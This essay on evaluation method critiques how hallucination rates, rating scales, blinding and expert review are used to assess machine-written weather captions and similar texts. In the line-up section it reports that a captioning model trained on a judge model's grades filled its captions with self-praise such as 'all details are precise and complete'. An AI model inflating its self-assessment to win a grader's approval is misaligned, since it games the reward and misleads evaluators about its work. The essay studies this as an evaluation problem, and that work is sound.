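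The error counts are now mainly of historical interest because the systems were far weaker than today's, but later studies have built on the method. Thomson and colleagues extended it to 90 stories, and Kasner and colleagues used a similar qualifying test before paying online workers to mark errors in 1,200 texts. Kasner and colleagues also had language models mark errors. Song and colleagues did the same, then had people mark errors in 240 of the texts as a check.

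Even with careful marking, the count depends on who does it. In the 90 stories, one annotator marked 1,753 errors and another 2,049, or 19.5 and 22.8 per story. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts, but only about a third of the marks overlapped, so similar totals can come from quite different lists of errors. The count also depends on the instructions. Kasner and colleagues had the model Llama 3.3 mark the same 84 texts under several prompts. It marked an average of 2.4 errors per text with the guidelines written for people, 3.4 without the detailed guidelines, and only 0.8 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step, because its reasoning tended to lead it to dismiss real errors.

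### Claims that drop out of the denominator

In a claim rate, unsupported claims can go in three places. Reviewers can count them as errors, count them as harmless, or leave them out altogether. Yu and colleagues leave them out. Their judge model labels each claim in a generated report as supported, refuted or neutral, going by a human forecaster's report. They then define precision as

supported / (supported + refuted).

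A neutral claim is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so it does not lower the system's precision. The exception is a report in which every claim is neutral, which gets a precision of zero. The evaluation combines precision with recall, the share of the forecaster's claims that the generated report supports.

This choice is reasonable because forecasters mention only some of the weather in their reports, so their leaving something out is poor evidence that it is false. One generated report gave rainfall totals of 50–70 mm in twelve hours. The system had found a maximum of about 70 mm in the data, but the forecaster had given no totals, so GPT-OSS labelled the claim neutral. Counting it as an error would have penalised the system for using its data.

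The drawback is that inventions get the same protection. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts "steadily" in the running example and treats the cold front as neutral. Five claims are then supported and one is refuted, for a precision of 83%. If the model adds thunder, fog and a strong wind, none of which the station can measure, precision is still 83%. The share of claims that are refuted or neutral rises from 29% to 50%, as it should. But the share of all claims that are refuted falls from 14% to 10%, so by that measure the caption improves when the model makes things up. If Zhang's rate did count claims, and counted only contradictions as errors, it would have this flaw. A share of captions does not, because adding invented claims to a faulty caption cannot remove its error.

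Yu and colleagues partly make up for the gap with a separate scoring rubric, in which one of the six criteria penalises invented timings and numbers. They also show how three judge models labelled one report, and the percentages below follow from those labels.

| Judge model | Supported | Refuted | Neutral | Precision | Refuted, of all claims | Refuted or neutral, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
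| GPT-OSS | 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemma | 8 | 1 | 0 | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| Mistral | 4 | 3 | 9 | 57% | 19% | 75% |

All three judges refuted the statement that the Southeast would be largely dry. Mistral split that statement in two and also refuted a later clause that repeated the idea, so it counted one mistake as three refuted claims. The report's error rate ranges from 11% to 75%, depending on the judge and the denominator.

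### When some errors matter more than others

All of these counts give every error the same weight. A caption that puts the pressure minimum at 13:00 instead of 14:00 counts the same as one that reports heavy rain on a dry day, although only the second is likely to make a farmer put off watering.

The obvious remedy is to weight errors by severity. Thomson and colleagues suggest adding a severity label to each marked error, and mention a 2022 study of medical notes that sorted errors into critical and non-critical. They also suggest asking annotators whether an error lowers their trust in the system. Readers might excuse "very strong" as a description of a strong performance, but not a wrong score. Labels on single errors can still miss their combined effect, because two errors in the same sentence may mislead more than either would alone.

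Turning the labels into one score is harder, because somebody has to choose the weights. If a serious error counts twice as much as a minor one, a caption with three minor errors scores worse than a caption with one serious error. If it counts five times as much, the order reverses. Neither weight is correct in general, so it seems better to publish the number of serious errors separately than to give only a total that depends on the weight chosen.

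How many errors are tolerable depends on the use. Thomson and Reiter guess that published sports stories must average fewer than one error each, and preferably no more than 0.1, while reports that support medical decisions would need to average fewer than 0.001. If 3.8% of MACC's captions contain a contradiction, they average at least 0.038 errors each, or roughly 0.24 in a text as long as one of Thomson and Reiter's basketball stories. That rate would be acceptable for a sports story, though above the preferred 0.1, and hundreds of times too high for a medical report.

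Zhang does not report how serious MACC's errors were. If the rate counts captions, the 15 or so faulty ones would fit on a page or two, and printing them beside their data in an appendix would let readers judge the severity.

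## Physical consistency and informativeness as rating scales

A hallucination rate doesn't measure whether an error-free caption is useful, and a reviewer who judges captions by how they sound will miss false ones that sound like good meteorology. Zhang's experts also scored the captions for physical consistency (how well a description fits the laws and known relations of its field) and informativeness (how much it tells the reader about these particular data). MACC averaged 4.82 and 4.65 out of 5, respectively. What these scores add to the 3.8% hallucination rate depends on how the experts interpreted the two criteria and used the five-point scale.

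### Plausible captions and true captions

Physical consistency and truth to the data are separate qualities, and a sentence can have either one without the other.

| | The record agrees | The record disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "Pressure reached its lowest point, 1002 hPa, at 14:00." The record shows exactly that. | "A cold front brought heavy rain." The rain gauge shows zero all day. |
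| Implausible | "Temperature jumped to 45 °C for an hour in January." The record does show this, because the sensor failed. | "Heavy snow fell while the temperature held at 12 °C." The record shows 12 °C and no precipitation. |

Anyone who knows a little about weather will catch the snow at 12 °C, even without the record. The heavy rain is a far more dangerous error because fronts often bring rain. Nothing in the sentence prompts a reader to check the claim, and a reviewer who has only the caption has no grounds for rejecting it.

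The false rain makes the running example more convincing. Sudden cooling, a pressure minimum and heavy rain typically accompany a cold front, whereas a front without rain is a little odd. A reviewer who scored physical consistency from the text alone might well give the caption a 5 with the false clause and a 4 without it.

True statements can look wrong even when the sensor is working. When a thunderstorm collapses at night, the sinking air sometimes warms a station by 10 °C or so within minutes, and a reviewer may find an accurate caption about this absurd. A low score would then penalise the model for reading the data correctly. Developers who used such scores to choose between systems could favour one that plays down strange readings. That would matter for Zhang's collection, whose volatile class contains roughly 1.2 million extreme events, such as falls in pressure of more than 24 hPa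 within a day. For a failed sensor, the best caption would report the 45 °C and add that the reading is probably a fault, which is both true to the record and physically sensible.

### One name for several qualities

Reviewers can keep these qualities apart only if the organisers define them, and organisers often don't. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed two decades of papers on generated text and found more than 200 terms for the qualities that researchers had asked people to judge. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, reports that the 204 named qualities, taken from 165 papers, could be mapped to only 71 distinct ones, so many qualities have several names. One name can also refer to different qualities, which is harder to notice. If one study uses "fluency" to mean smooth prose and another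 uses it to mean correct grammar, comparing their fluency scores is meaningless.

"Physical consistency" could mean that the claims obey the laws of physics, agree with one another, or match the readings. Zhang doesn't define it for the blind review. For the routine quality check on the captions, however, Zhang had experts judge "physical alignment", which asks whether a caption accurately reflects the trends, extremes and statistics of the record. If the eight experts understood physical consistency in the same way, the 4.82 and the 3.8% largely measure the same thing, faithfulness to the data, and the high score is not separate evidence that the meteorology is sound.

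Answering one question in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, would have settled whether "physical consistency" meant truth to the data or conformity with the laws of physics. The question has an option for criteria that assess a text relative to its input. That option covers truth to the data but not conformity with the laws of physics, which a reviewer could judge without seeing the input.

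### Why an error rate needs a companion

A low hallucination rate means little unless the reader also knows how informative the captions are. The caption "Temperature varied during the day" is true of nearly every day at nearly every station, so a system that wrote nothing else would have a hallucination rate close to zero and would be useless. Any system can lower its rate by replacing "12.4 °C" with "mild" and "at 14:00" with "in the afternoon", or by leaving out the cold front.

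One way to make informativeness exact is to ask how many other records a description would fit. If it fits a share *p* of all records, it carries

−log₂ *p*

bits of information. If "temperature varied during the day" fits 99 records in 100, it carries about 0.01 bits. If only one record in a thousand shows a fall from 12.4 to 3.1 °C, a caption reporting that fall carries about 10 bits. The formula makes sense only for true statements. "Heavy rain fell" excludes most records, but the correct one is among those it excludes.

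Reviewers who score informativeness by impression may not discount false details. A caption that mentions a cold front and heavy rain seems more informative than one that doesn't, so a reviewer could give it an extra point for a false detail. Zhang deserves credit for reporting informativeness alongside the hallucination rate. MACC's high informativeness score would be stronger evidence if the experts were told to credit only what the record supports, but Zhang does not report their instructions.

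### Picking the record out of a line-up

*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang of MeteoCap-3B) measures informativeness with a matching test instead of ratings. A language model receives a caption and four series of numbers, and has to pick the series that the caption describes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Because models may favour a particular position, such as the first, the researchers ask the question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and calculate the share of correct picks.

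The difficulty depends on the three wrong options, which are real series of the same length whose average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum are closest to those of the right one. A caption that gives only the general level and range won't identify the right series, so it has to describe the shape.

The test is meant to train captioning models by rewarding a model whenever the reader picks correctly from its caption. The researchers started with a small model that takes a line chart as input and trained copies of it in different ways. They tested the copies' captions on two collections, BEDTime and Zhou et al.'s CaTS-Bench, using two readers that were not used in training.

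| Who wrote the captions | Correct picks, BEDTime | Correct picks, CaTS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 55.0% | 75.1% |
| Small model, trained to imitate a model 24 times larger | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Small model, trained on grades from a judge model | 54.4% | 69.4% |
| Small model, trained with LineupRL | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| The larger model itself | 60.5% | 80.3% |
| A text model that reads the numbers instead of a chart | 91.9% | 99.1% |

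LineupRL's captions were more distinctive than those of the larger model. Training on a judge model's grades made the captions less distinctive than they were before training. The reason may be self-praise, which makes up much of one example, including the claim that "all details are precise and complete".

The choice of wrong options matters a great deal. A copy trained against randomly chosen series came 98% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in training, compared with 87% for the copy trained against close ones. Its task was easier, because a caption giving only the rough level of the series was enough to distinguish it from the others. But when the final tests used close alternatives, readers picked correctly 70% of the time from its captions, compared with 80% from the other copy's.

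A line-up is a good test for vagueness but a poor one for hallucination. The caption in the running example would probably pass, since few other days have a fall from 12.4 to 3.1 °C and a minimum of 1002 hPa at 14:00. The invented rain would affect the pick only if one of the wrong options were a wet day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct pick does not guarantee that every statement in the caption is correct. They also tested only single-variable series, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on weather records with five variables.

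### Length, coverage and usefulness

Informativeness is easy to confuse with length. The copy trained against random series wrote longer captions than the one trained against close series, averaging 738 characters compared with 667, but its captions identified their series less often. Some texts are long because they contain repetition or describe the chart's axes. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* has a separate category for properties where more is sometimes better and sometimes worse, and length belongs in it.

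Coverage, the share of relevant topics that a text mentions, is closer to informativeness but still different. *LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns four hours of phone and smartwatch readings into a short account of the wearer's symptoms of depression and anxiety. Thirteen mental health experts rated 117 accounts, 39 each from LENS and two rival systems. Beside each account, they saw a table of 12 symptoms as reported by the patient. For each symptom, they answered yes or no to whether the account mentioned it and whether it described the severity accurately. The researchers converted the number of yeses into a score from 1 to 5.

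LENS averaged 4.23 for mentioning symptoms and 2.61 for describing them accurately. A score of 4 meant 8 to 11 of the 12 symptoms, a 3 meant 6 or 7, and a 2 meant 3 to 5. The typical account mentioned most of the symptoms but got the severity of perhaps half of them right. A competing system that worked from charts had a similar gap, scoring 4.46 and 2.69. Reviewers who rated only thoroughness would have scored both systems highly.

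Xu and colleagues also gave LENS the wrong person's readings. The wording stayed as close to the reference texts as before, and a judge model's score for matching the patient's reported symptoms fell by only a fifth, from 0.60 to about 0.48. The fall is evidence that LENS uses the sensor data, as the researchers say. But it was small enough that much of what the accounts said must have suited other patients in the study about equally well. All the patients had a diagnosis of major depression, so a system could say many things about any of them that were probably true but not very informative.

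Usefulness depends on the reader. A farmer may care only about the rain and a pilot mostly about the wind, so the same caption can be informative and still useless to one of them. A caption that listed all 840 readings of a week would identify the record perfectly but help nobody. The text model in the table above came close to a perfect score in the line-up on CaTS-Bench, yet its captions included less of the reference captions' content than LineupRL's did. The best way to measure usefulness is to watch what people do with a text. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which neonatal intensive-care staff chose better treatments after reading text summaries than after looking at graphs of the same data.

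### What a five-point score records

A score from 1 to 5 puts a text into one of five ordered categories, but the distances between categories may not be meaningful. The LENS scale shows this because its categories have known widths. Accounts that mention 8 and 11 symptoms both get a 4, but one that mentions 12 gets a 5. On a scale of impressions, nobody knows the widths. Averaging still treats every step as equal, so a half-point difference near the top may not represent the same improvement as one in the middle.

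An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Suppose 400 captions receive one score each. The average is 4.82 if 328 get a 5 and 72 get a 4, but it is also 4.82 if 382 get a 5 and 18 get a 1. Every caption in the first set is at least good, while 18 in the second are very bad. The standard deviation would distinguish the two sets, since it is 0.38 for the first and 0.83 for the second.

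Zhang reports a standard deviation of 0.15 for MACC's 4.82, which is smaller than either. Individual whole-number scores cannot produce a value this small, because the set of fours and fives above has the smallest spread possible for that average. Five of Zhang's six standard deviations are too small in this way. Unless the experts could give fractional scores, the figures must describe the spread of averages, either each caption's average over several experts or each expert's average over many captions.

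If the figures describe captions, at most two of the 400 can have averaged 3 or less. The squared distances of the caption averages from 4.82 must add up to 400 × 0.15², which is 9, and each caption that averaged 3 or less would contribute at least 1.82², or about 3.3. Yet about 15 captions contained a contradiction, if the 3.8% is a share of captions, so at least 13 of them must have averaged above 3 for physical consistency. Under this reading, most of MACC's errors belong in the plausible but false cell of the table, where a reader is least likely to notice them. If the figures describe the experts instead, they show only that all eight were about equally generous.

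Scores so close to the maximum also cause a ceiling effect. If the experts used whole numbers, at least 82% of MACC's scores for physical consistency were fives. A better system could score at most 0.18 higher, and an expert who gave one caption a five could not rate a better one higher. A ceiling also tends to reduce the spread of scores, so MACC's smaller standard deviation is weak evidence that its quality varies less than that of the other systems.

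A halo effect occurs when a reviewer's general impression of a text affects every score. An expert who likes a caption's professional tone may rate it highly for both physical consistency and informativeness without considering each separately. Zhang's results are compatible with a halo effect, since the three systems rank in the same order on both scales and Claude-4.5 leads GPT-4o by exactly 0.23 points on each. The results are equally compatible with the simpler explanation that better systems are better at both. Organisers could test for a halo effect by adding a few captions that are good in one respect and bad in the other. For example, "Temperature varied during the day" should get the top score for consistency and the lowest for informativeness, so reviewers who give it two middling scores are rating a general impression.

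### Scales with written anchors

An anchor is a description of what a particular score means. Without anchors, as on Zhang's published scales, each reviewer has to set a private standard. The rubric that Yu and colleagues wrote for weather reports has anchors at 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 on each of six ten-point scales:

- fidelity to the main features of the weather, with nothing invented and nothing important left out
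- precision about where and when
- choice and ranking of hazards
- correct reasoning about causes
- plausible temperatures and types of precipitation
- restraint, meaning no invented figures and no more certainty than the evidence allows

On the plausibility scale, a 5 means "Mostly plausible; limited temperature evolution detail, but no major thermodynamic errors." A report gets a 3 if it adds a push of cold air that brings wintry weather to areas where nobody forecast it, or if it omits a change in the type of precipitation that the human forecaster mentioned. Such an omission doesn't make a report physically implausible, but the rubric compares each report with a forecaster's throughout, so this scale partly measures fidelity. The six scales also overlap in other ways. Invented heavy rain would lower a report's scores for fidelity, hazards and restraint, so one mistake would count three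 times in the average.

Yu and colleagues tested their rubric on reports whose quality they already knew. A language model paraphrased some forecasters' reports faithfully and corrupted others by deleting claims or inserting claims about unrelated weather. The model then revised the criteria and anchors over several rounds to make the scores separate the two groups. The researchers chose the third version and tried it on 50 more examples before using it. Organisers of a human review could similarly plant errors in a few captions and check whether the experts' scores drop.

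Some evidence suggests that fuller definitions help. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), the researchers damaged texts in specific ways and asked people which qualities the damage affected. When the definitions were more detailed, the answers were more consistent and more often matched what the researchers had intended, up to 94.4% of the time. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* likewise warns that vague criteria can lower agreement between reviewers, but adds that careful specification takes work. Somebody has to write the anchors, and reviewers have to learn and apply them.

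Anchors also don't guarantee that a score means the same thing to everyone. Three judge models used Yu and colleagues' rubric to score the same reports from the best system, and their averages were 3.3, 7.6 and 8.0 out of 10. People may vary less, but a single score of 4.82 on a scale without anchors is hard to interpret. The comparison between systems is safer because the same experts scored all three, so their personal standards, however generous, applied equally to MACC and the other two.

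### High scores beside wrong labels

In *OmniClimate-TC*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked experts for both scores and verdicts of right or wrong, so the two can be compared. The dataset contains questions and answers about maps of wind and rain in 2,489 tropical cyclones. For each cyclone, the researchers use formulas to derive eight labels from the weather data, such as where the rain was heaviest, how strong the wind became and whether the wind field was symmetric. The ninth item is a short written summary of the physical impact.

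Two specialists in tropical meteorology reviewed all nine items for 40 cyclones, 360 in total, with fairly good agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.72).

| What the experts judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency between the maps and the physics, 1 to 5 | 4.32 |
| Physical plausibility, 1 to 5 | 4.47 |
| Informativeness, 1 to 5 | 4.23 |
| Labels verified as correct | 277 of 320 (86.6%) |
| Impact summaries judged acceptable | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

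The items averaged above 4 on every scale, but about one label in seven was wrong, or slightly more than one per cyclone. These figures are compatible, since the labels would have averaged 4.46 if the experts had given every correct label a 5 and every wrong label a 1. Most people who saw 4.46 out of 5 would probably not guess that one label in seven was completely wrong.

The experts may also have given some wrong labels high marks because they were believable. Plausibility had the highest average of the three, which fits that explanation, although the lead is small. We can't tell from the averages which of these happened. Some of the 43 errors may also be borderline cases. For example, the symmetry formula compares the total wind in the four quarters around the point of strongest wind, and the field counts as symmetric if an index of the difference is at most 0.15. A cyclone at 0.16 gets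 a different label, and an expert looking at the map could reasonably disagree with it.

Xiao and colleagues treat both the scores and the verdicts as evidence that their collection is reliable. The verdicts are more useful to anyone training a model on the collection, because they show where the errors are. Labels for the structure of the wind and rain were wrong in 7 of 80 cases, and labels for their extent were wrong in 13.

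## What reviewers must not know, and what they must know

Reviewers need to know enough about the weather to spot false statements, but they may excuse those statements if they know too much about where a caption came from. Zhang reports that the eight experts worked independently and blind, but does not specify what the organisers hid from them. Researchers use "blind" for several arrangements, each of which guards against a different mistake.

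### What organisers can hide

| What reviewers are not told | What they might do if they knew |
|---|---|
| Which system wrote the text | Trust a famous model, or one built by a colleague |
| Whether a person or a machine wrote it | Read machine-written text more harshly |
| What the organisers hope to find | Give the expected winner the benefit of the doubt |
| What other reviewers decided | Follow a colleague instead of checking |
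| What an automated checker decided | Look only where the checker found a problem |

Reviewers who are not told which model wrote an answer may still know that a model wrote it. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on life cycle assessment, the practice of estimating a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Seventeen practitioners submitted 168 reviews of the models' answers. They saw the question and the full answer but not the name of the model. They knew that every answer came from an AI model, and they judged 37% of the answers to contain inaccurate or misleading information.

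If that knowledge made the practitioners stricter, 37% is too high. The extra strictness would distort the comparison between the eleven models much less, because it would apply to all of them. But in a study that compares models with people, it would count only against the models. That is why the meteorologists who worked for Yu and colleagues did not know which claims came from human forecasters.

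Organisers need to hide reviewers' verdicts from one another only at first. Thomson and Reiter would have liked their annotators to discuss difficult cases and reach a consensus, but this was hard to arrange with online workers. Discussion can help a reviewer who has misread a column, but if it comes too early, all three reviewers may end up giving one person's opinion. It is safest for reviewers to record their verdicts alone before discussing them, and for organisers to keep the verdicts from before and after the discussion.

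Reviewers should always see the source data. A blind reviewer needs the weather record, just as a doctor who does not know which treatment a patient received still examines the patient.

Reviewers should also see the readings straight from the station. If they saw MACC's list of features instead, they would miss any error MACC made while preparing it, which would favour MACC over its rivals.

### When the writing reveals the writer

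Reviewers can sometimes recognize a system by its writing even when its name is removed. MACC's writers receive technical tags such as "frontogenesis" (the formation or strengthening of a front). An expert who had read twenty captions might notice that about a third of them used such terms and guess that these came from the new system. Length can identify a system just as easily if one writes 45 words and another writes 90. Showing all three captions for a record side by side makes the differences easier to spot.

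Organisers can reduce these clues by giving every system the same word limit and removing headings and other formatting. Rewriting all the captions in one style would hide more clues, but it could also introduce or remove errors.

The simplest way to test whether blinding worked is to ask reviewers to guess who wrote each caption. If they guess after checking a caption, they may credit the accurate ones to the system they expect to win, and many correct guesses would then show only that they had guessed which system was best. Asking them beforehand avoids this, but may start them thinking about who wrote the captions.

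A better method is to wait until the review is over, tell the reviewers the names of the three systems, and ask them to identify which system wrote each of a set of new captions, shown without the data. With 60 captions, 20 from each system, a reviewer who is guessing will get about 20 right. A guesser would score 28 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the reviewer could recognise the systems. The organisers could then no longer rule out that recognition had changed some verdicts, though the score would not prove that it had.

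The readers Zhou and colleagues tested could not tell model-written captions from ones that people had rewritten. This is only mildly reassuring for Zhang's review, where breaking the blind would have meant telling one system from another.

### What happens when assessors know

The best evidence on blinding comes from medicine. In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors made the treatments look better, exaggerating the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). The results varied a great deal between trials, and in some the unblinded assessors judged the treatment less favourably than the blinded assessors did.

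In the typical trial, the assessors produced this exaggeration by misclassifying only about 3% of the patients. The same share of Zhang's 400 captions would be 12. If MACC's 3.8% is a share of captions, the experts flagged about 15 of them, and if they had wrongly passed another 12, the true number would be 27, or 6.8%. That would still be well below Claude-4.5's 18.2%, but nearly twice the published rate.

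Knowing which treatment a patient received can also bias an assessor's ratings on a scale. In a companion review from 2013, Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed 16 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had used a measurement scale. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the average effect by 68%, although the confidence interval was very wide, from 14% to 230%.

Not all the medical evidence agrees. In *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), including Hróbjartsson, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments and found no average difference, even for subjective outcomes. Their study was much larger than the earlier reviews, but the trials it compared may have differed in many ways besides blinding. The earlier reviews compared two assessments within the same trial, so they are better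 evidence of how knowledge affects an assessor. However, researchers may be more likely to use both kinds of assessor when they already suspect bias, which would make the earlier averages too high for trials in general.

Experiments with text show that a label alone can change people's judgements. Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024). The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

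In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Tiffany Zhu, Iain Weissburg and colleagues asked people to compare human and machine writing. The raters could not tell the two apart without labels, but they strongly preferred whatever was labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

The people in these experiments were not specialists checking a text against a table. If a text reports heavy rain and the table's rainfall column is all zeros, prejudice has little room to affect a reviewer's judgment. It could matter more for a disputed word like "steadily" and for scores on a five-point scale.

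### Correcting a machine's verdict

Sometimes reviewers start from an automated verdict and correct it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained WeatherSyn, a model that writes four-day forecasts from weather maps. For 144 cases from their test set, four judge models ranked the reports of eleven systems, including three versions of WeatherSyn. Three experts then reviewed the rankings and changed those they disagreed with. They could also consult the original forecasts by meteorologists.

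The table shows how often the two leading systems came first.

| | Factual consistency: judge models | Factual consistency: after experts | Summary quality: judge models | Summary quality: after experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherSyn (final version) | 33% | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 29% | 27% | 31% |

The experts' corrections eliminated WeatherSyn's lead. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that WeatherSyn beats all its rivals on every measure, but their own expert figures do not support this.

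The experts did not accept all of the judge models' decisions, but they may still have accepted too many. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The judge models' ranking also stood unless an expert changed it, so an expert who was tired or unsure would have left it alone.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a suggested answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

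If anchoring had a similar effect on the weather experts, they corrected too little, and Gemini 3 Pro may really have been ahead. Or they may have corrected every mistake, and the two systems are about equal. Nobody can tell which, because every expert saw the judge models' rankings before ranking the reports.

The design saves time, because ranking everything from scratch would mean reading 1,584 reports. As a compromise, the experts could rank a random quarter of the cases, 36 in all, before they see any automated ranking. If these unaided rankings resembled the corrected ones, the organisers could use the quicker method for the rest with more confidence.

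### Who built the system and who tested it

Finding reviewers who are independent of the authors is harder than hiding names from them. Eight meteorologists with PhDs helped to build MeteoCap-3B by checking captions, and eight PhD-level meteorologists took part in the blind test. Zhang does not say whether they were the same people, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone acted improperly. Meteorologists with time to read hundreds of captions are hard to find, so using the same group twice would be understandable.

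Reviewers who had helped build the collection would have already checked many MACC captions, so they would be better at recognising them. Even if the blinding were perfect, honest reviewers might unintentionally apply the same standards that had shaped those captions. Suppose the experts had accepted any sharp cooling as a cold front while building the collection. MACC would have kept producing such captions, and the same experts would have accepted them again in the test. Eight other meteorologists might have accepted them only if the pressure had also risen.

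It is also unclear whether the MACC captions in the test had already passed a human check. If they had, the 3.8% would reflect the work of both MACC and its human editors, while GPT-4o and Claude-4.5 had no editors. The published pass rate of 94.2% allows a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose the pass rate counts captions, the experts discarded the 5.8% that failed, and every discarded caption contained a contradiction. MACC's rate without human help would then be 5.8% plus 3.8% of the remaining 94.2%, or about 9.4%. That is two and a half times the published 3.8% but only about half of Claude-4.5's rate. MACC's rate could be higher if the experts had also corrected captions before passing them.

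If Zhang drew the 400 instances from the whole collection, the experts seem unlikely to have checked them beforehand. Eight people reading one caption a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than a century to read a hundred million captions. The experts can therefore have checked only a small part of the collection, and almost every caption in a random sample would be one that nobody had read. Zhang does not say where the sample came from, or whether MACC wrote new captions for the test, so an earlier check remains possible.

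In the study by Song and colleagues, three of the researchers annotated the texts themselves because they thought the task too complex for online workers. They worked separately, with the source data displayed beside each text. Their description of the procedure does not mention hiding the systems' names. They knew the hypothesis, which was that small models would do best if they learned from texts written by a larger model, a method called distillation.

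Their results show how hard it is to detect bias afterwards. The judge model GPT-5.1 found fewer errors per text in the large models' writing than in the distilled models' writing in four of the five subjects, while the researchers found fewer in only two. The choice of texts explains this difference at least as well as favouritism towards the distilled models does. The researchers had picked inputs for which GPT-5.1 had found errors in the large models' texts, so the sample was bound to make the large models look worse. On weather reports, the researchers marked more than twice as many errors in the distilled model's texts, 1.67 on average compared with 0.78. If the annotators had been independent, readers would not have had to consider favouritism as an explanation.

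Independence is also a matter of degree. Donaldson and colleagues recruited reviewers from a United Nations working group on AI and life cycle assessment, from the group's professional contacts and through social media. The survey was part of the group's work, and these reviewers may have helped to shape the criteria. But none of the eleven models was the group's own, so the reviewers had no obvious reason to prefer one. This makes the usual worry, that reviewers will favour their own system, much weaker.

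### What an expert adds

Non-experts can sometimes rank systems almost as well as experts. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (Belz and Reiter, 2006), 30 people rated wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, written by five computer systems and by people. Nine of the raters had experience reading such forecasts and 21 did not. Both groups ranked the same system first and the same one last, and their average scores for the systems had a correlation of about 0.85.

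This does not show that non-experts can find false statements, because the raters judged readability, clarity and general appropriateness, and only the experts saw the weather data. The non-experts could tell that a forecast was clumsy, but not that it gave the wrong wind speed. Averaging over 21 people also hides mistakes about single texts, which matter when the aim is to flag each false caption.

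How much knowledge reviewers need depends on the claim. In the running example, anyone who can read a table can reject the claim of heavy rain, but only someone who knows how fronts behave can judge whether the readings support a cold front. A reviewer who flags only plain contradictions therefore needs to know less meteorology than one who scores physical consistency. Thomson and Reiter's three annotators all regularly played or watched basketball, but the researchers doubt that online workers could annotate medical texts.

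Someone who knows a subject may also be poor at finding errors in a text about it. A meteorologist, for example, may have interpreted charts for years without ever checking a text claim by claim. Thomson and Reiter tested this skill directly with a qualifying exercise on a story with known errors, and only four of the eighteen candidates passed. As a further check, the researchers marked all 21 stories themselves and got similar results.

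Even these annotators missed errors. The final list contained 418 errors, so the three annotators had 1,254 chances to mark one. In 117 cases, or about 9%, one annotator did not mark an error that the other two had marked. The researchers looked at such cases and concluded that the annotator had usually overlooked a real error. The true share of misses must be higher, because an error that only one annotator noticed would not normally have reached the list.

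Zhang does not report any test or training for the eight experts. Donaldson and colleagues asked for at least five years of professional experience and ran a trial with people from the same group, which led them to add a welcome guide and revise the questions. Experience is easy to ask for, but it is an indirect sign of skill at finding errors. A short test with known errors would measure that skill and take perhaps an hour of each expert's time.

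### Planted errors

A reviewer who passes a test may later start skimming. Organisers can check for this by mixing in captions they know to be false and counting how many each reviewer catches.

Planting errors matters most when real ones are rare, because people often miss things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who read only MACC captions would meet a contradiction in about one caption in 26 and might stop looking carefully. Shuffling the three systems' captions together, as a blind comparison should, would raise the share with a contradiction to about 15%, and the other systems' errors would help keep reviewers alert.

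Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NextMe-800*, used planted errors to check captions of video from a camera worn by one volunteer. They randomly sampled 613 short captions and added false ones, which made up about 20% of what the annotators saw, implying roughly 150 planted errors. Four annotators flagged errors independently, and the researchers excluded one from the final analysis for catching too few of the planted errors. The other three found no errors in 88.25% of the real captions. The remaining 11.75% were flagged by at least one annotator, including 3.36% that were flagged by more than one.

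Without the planted errors, the careless annotator would have been hard to identify, because someone who flags very little may be inattentive or may be reading good captions. The organisers know the planted errors are there, so they can tell the difference by checking whether the annotator flagged them.

Excluding a reviewer can also distort the result. Meng and colleagues counted a caption as flagged if any annotator had flagged it, so removing an annotator could lower the error rate but never raise it. Leaving out someone who misses most planted errors is reasonable, but organisers should choose the passing mark before they see the results. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, pick the one that makes their system look best.

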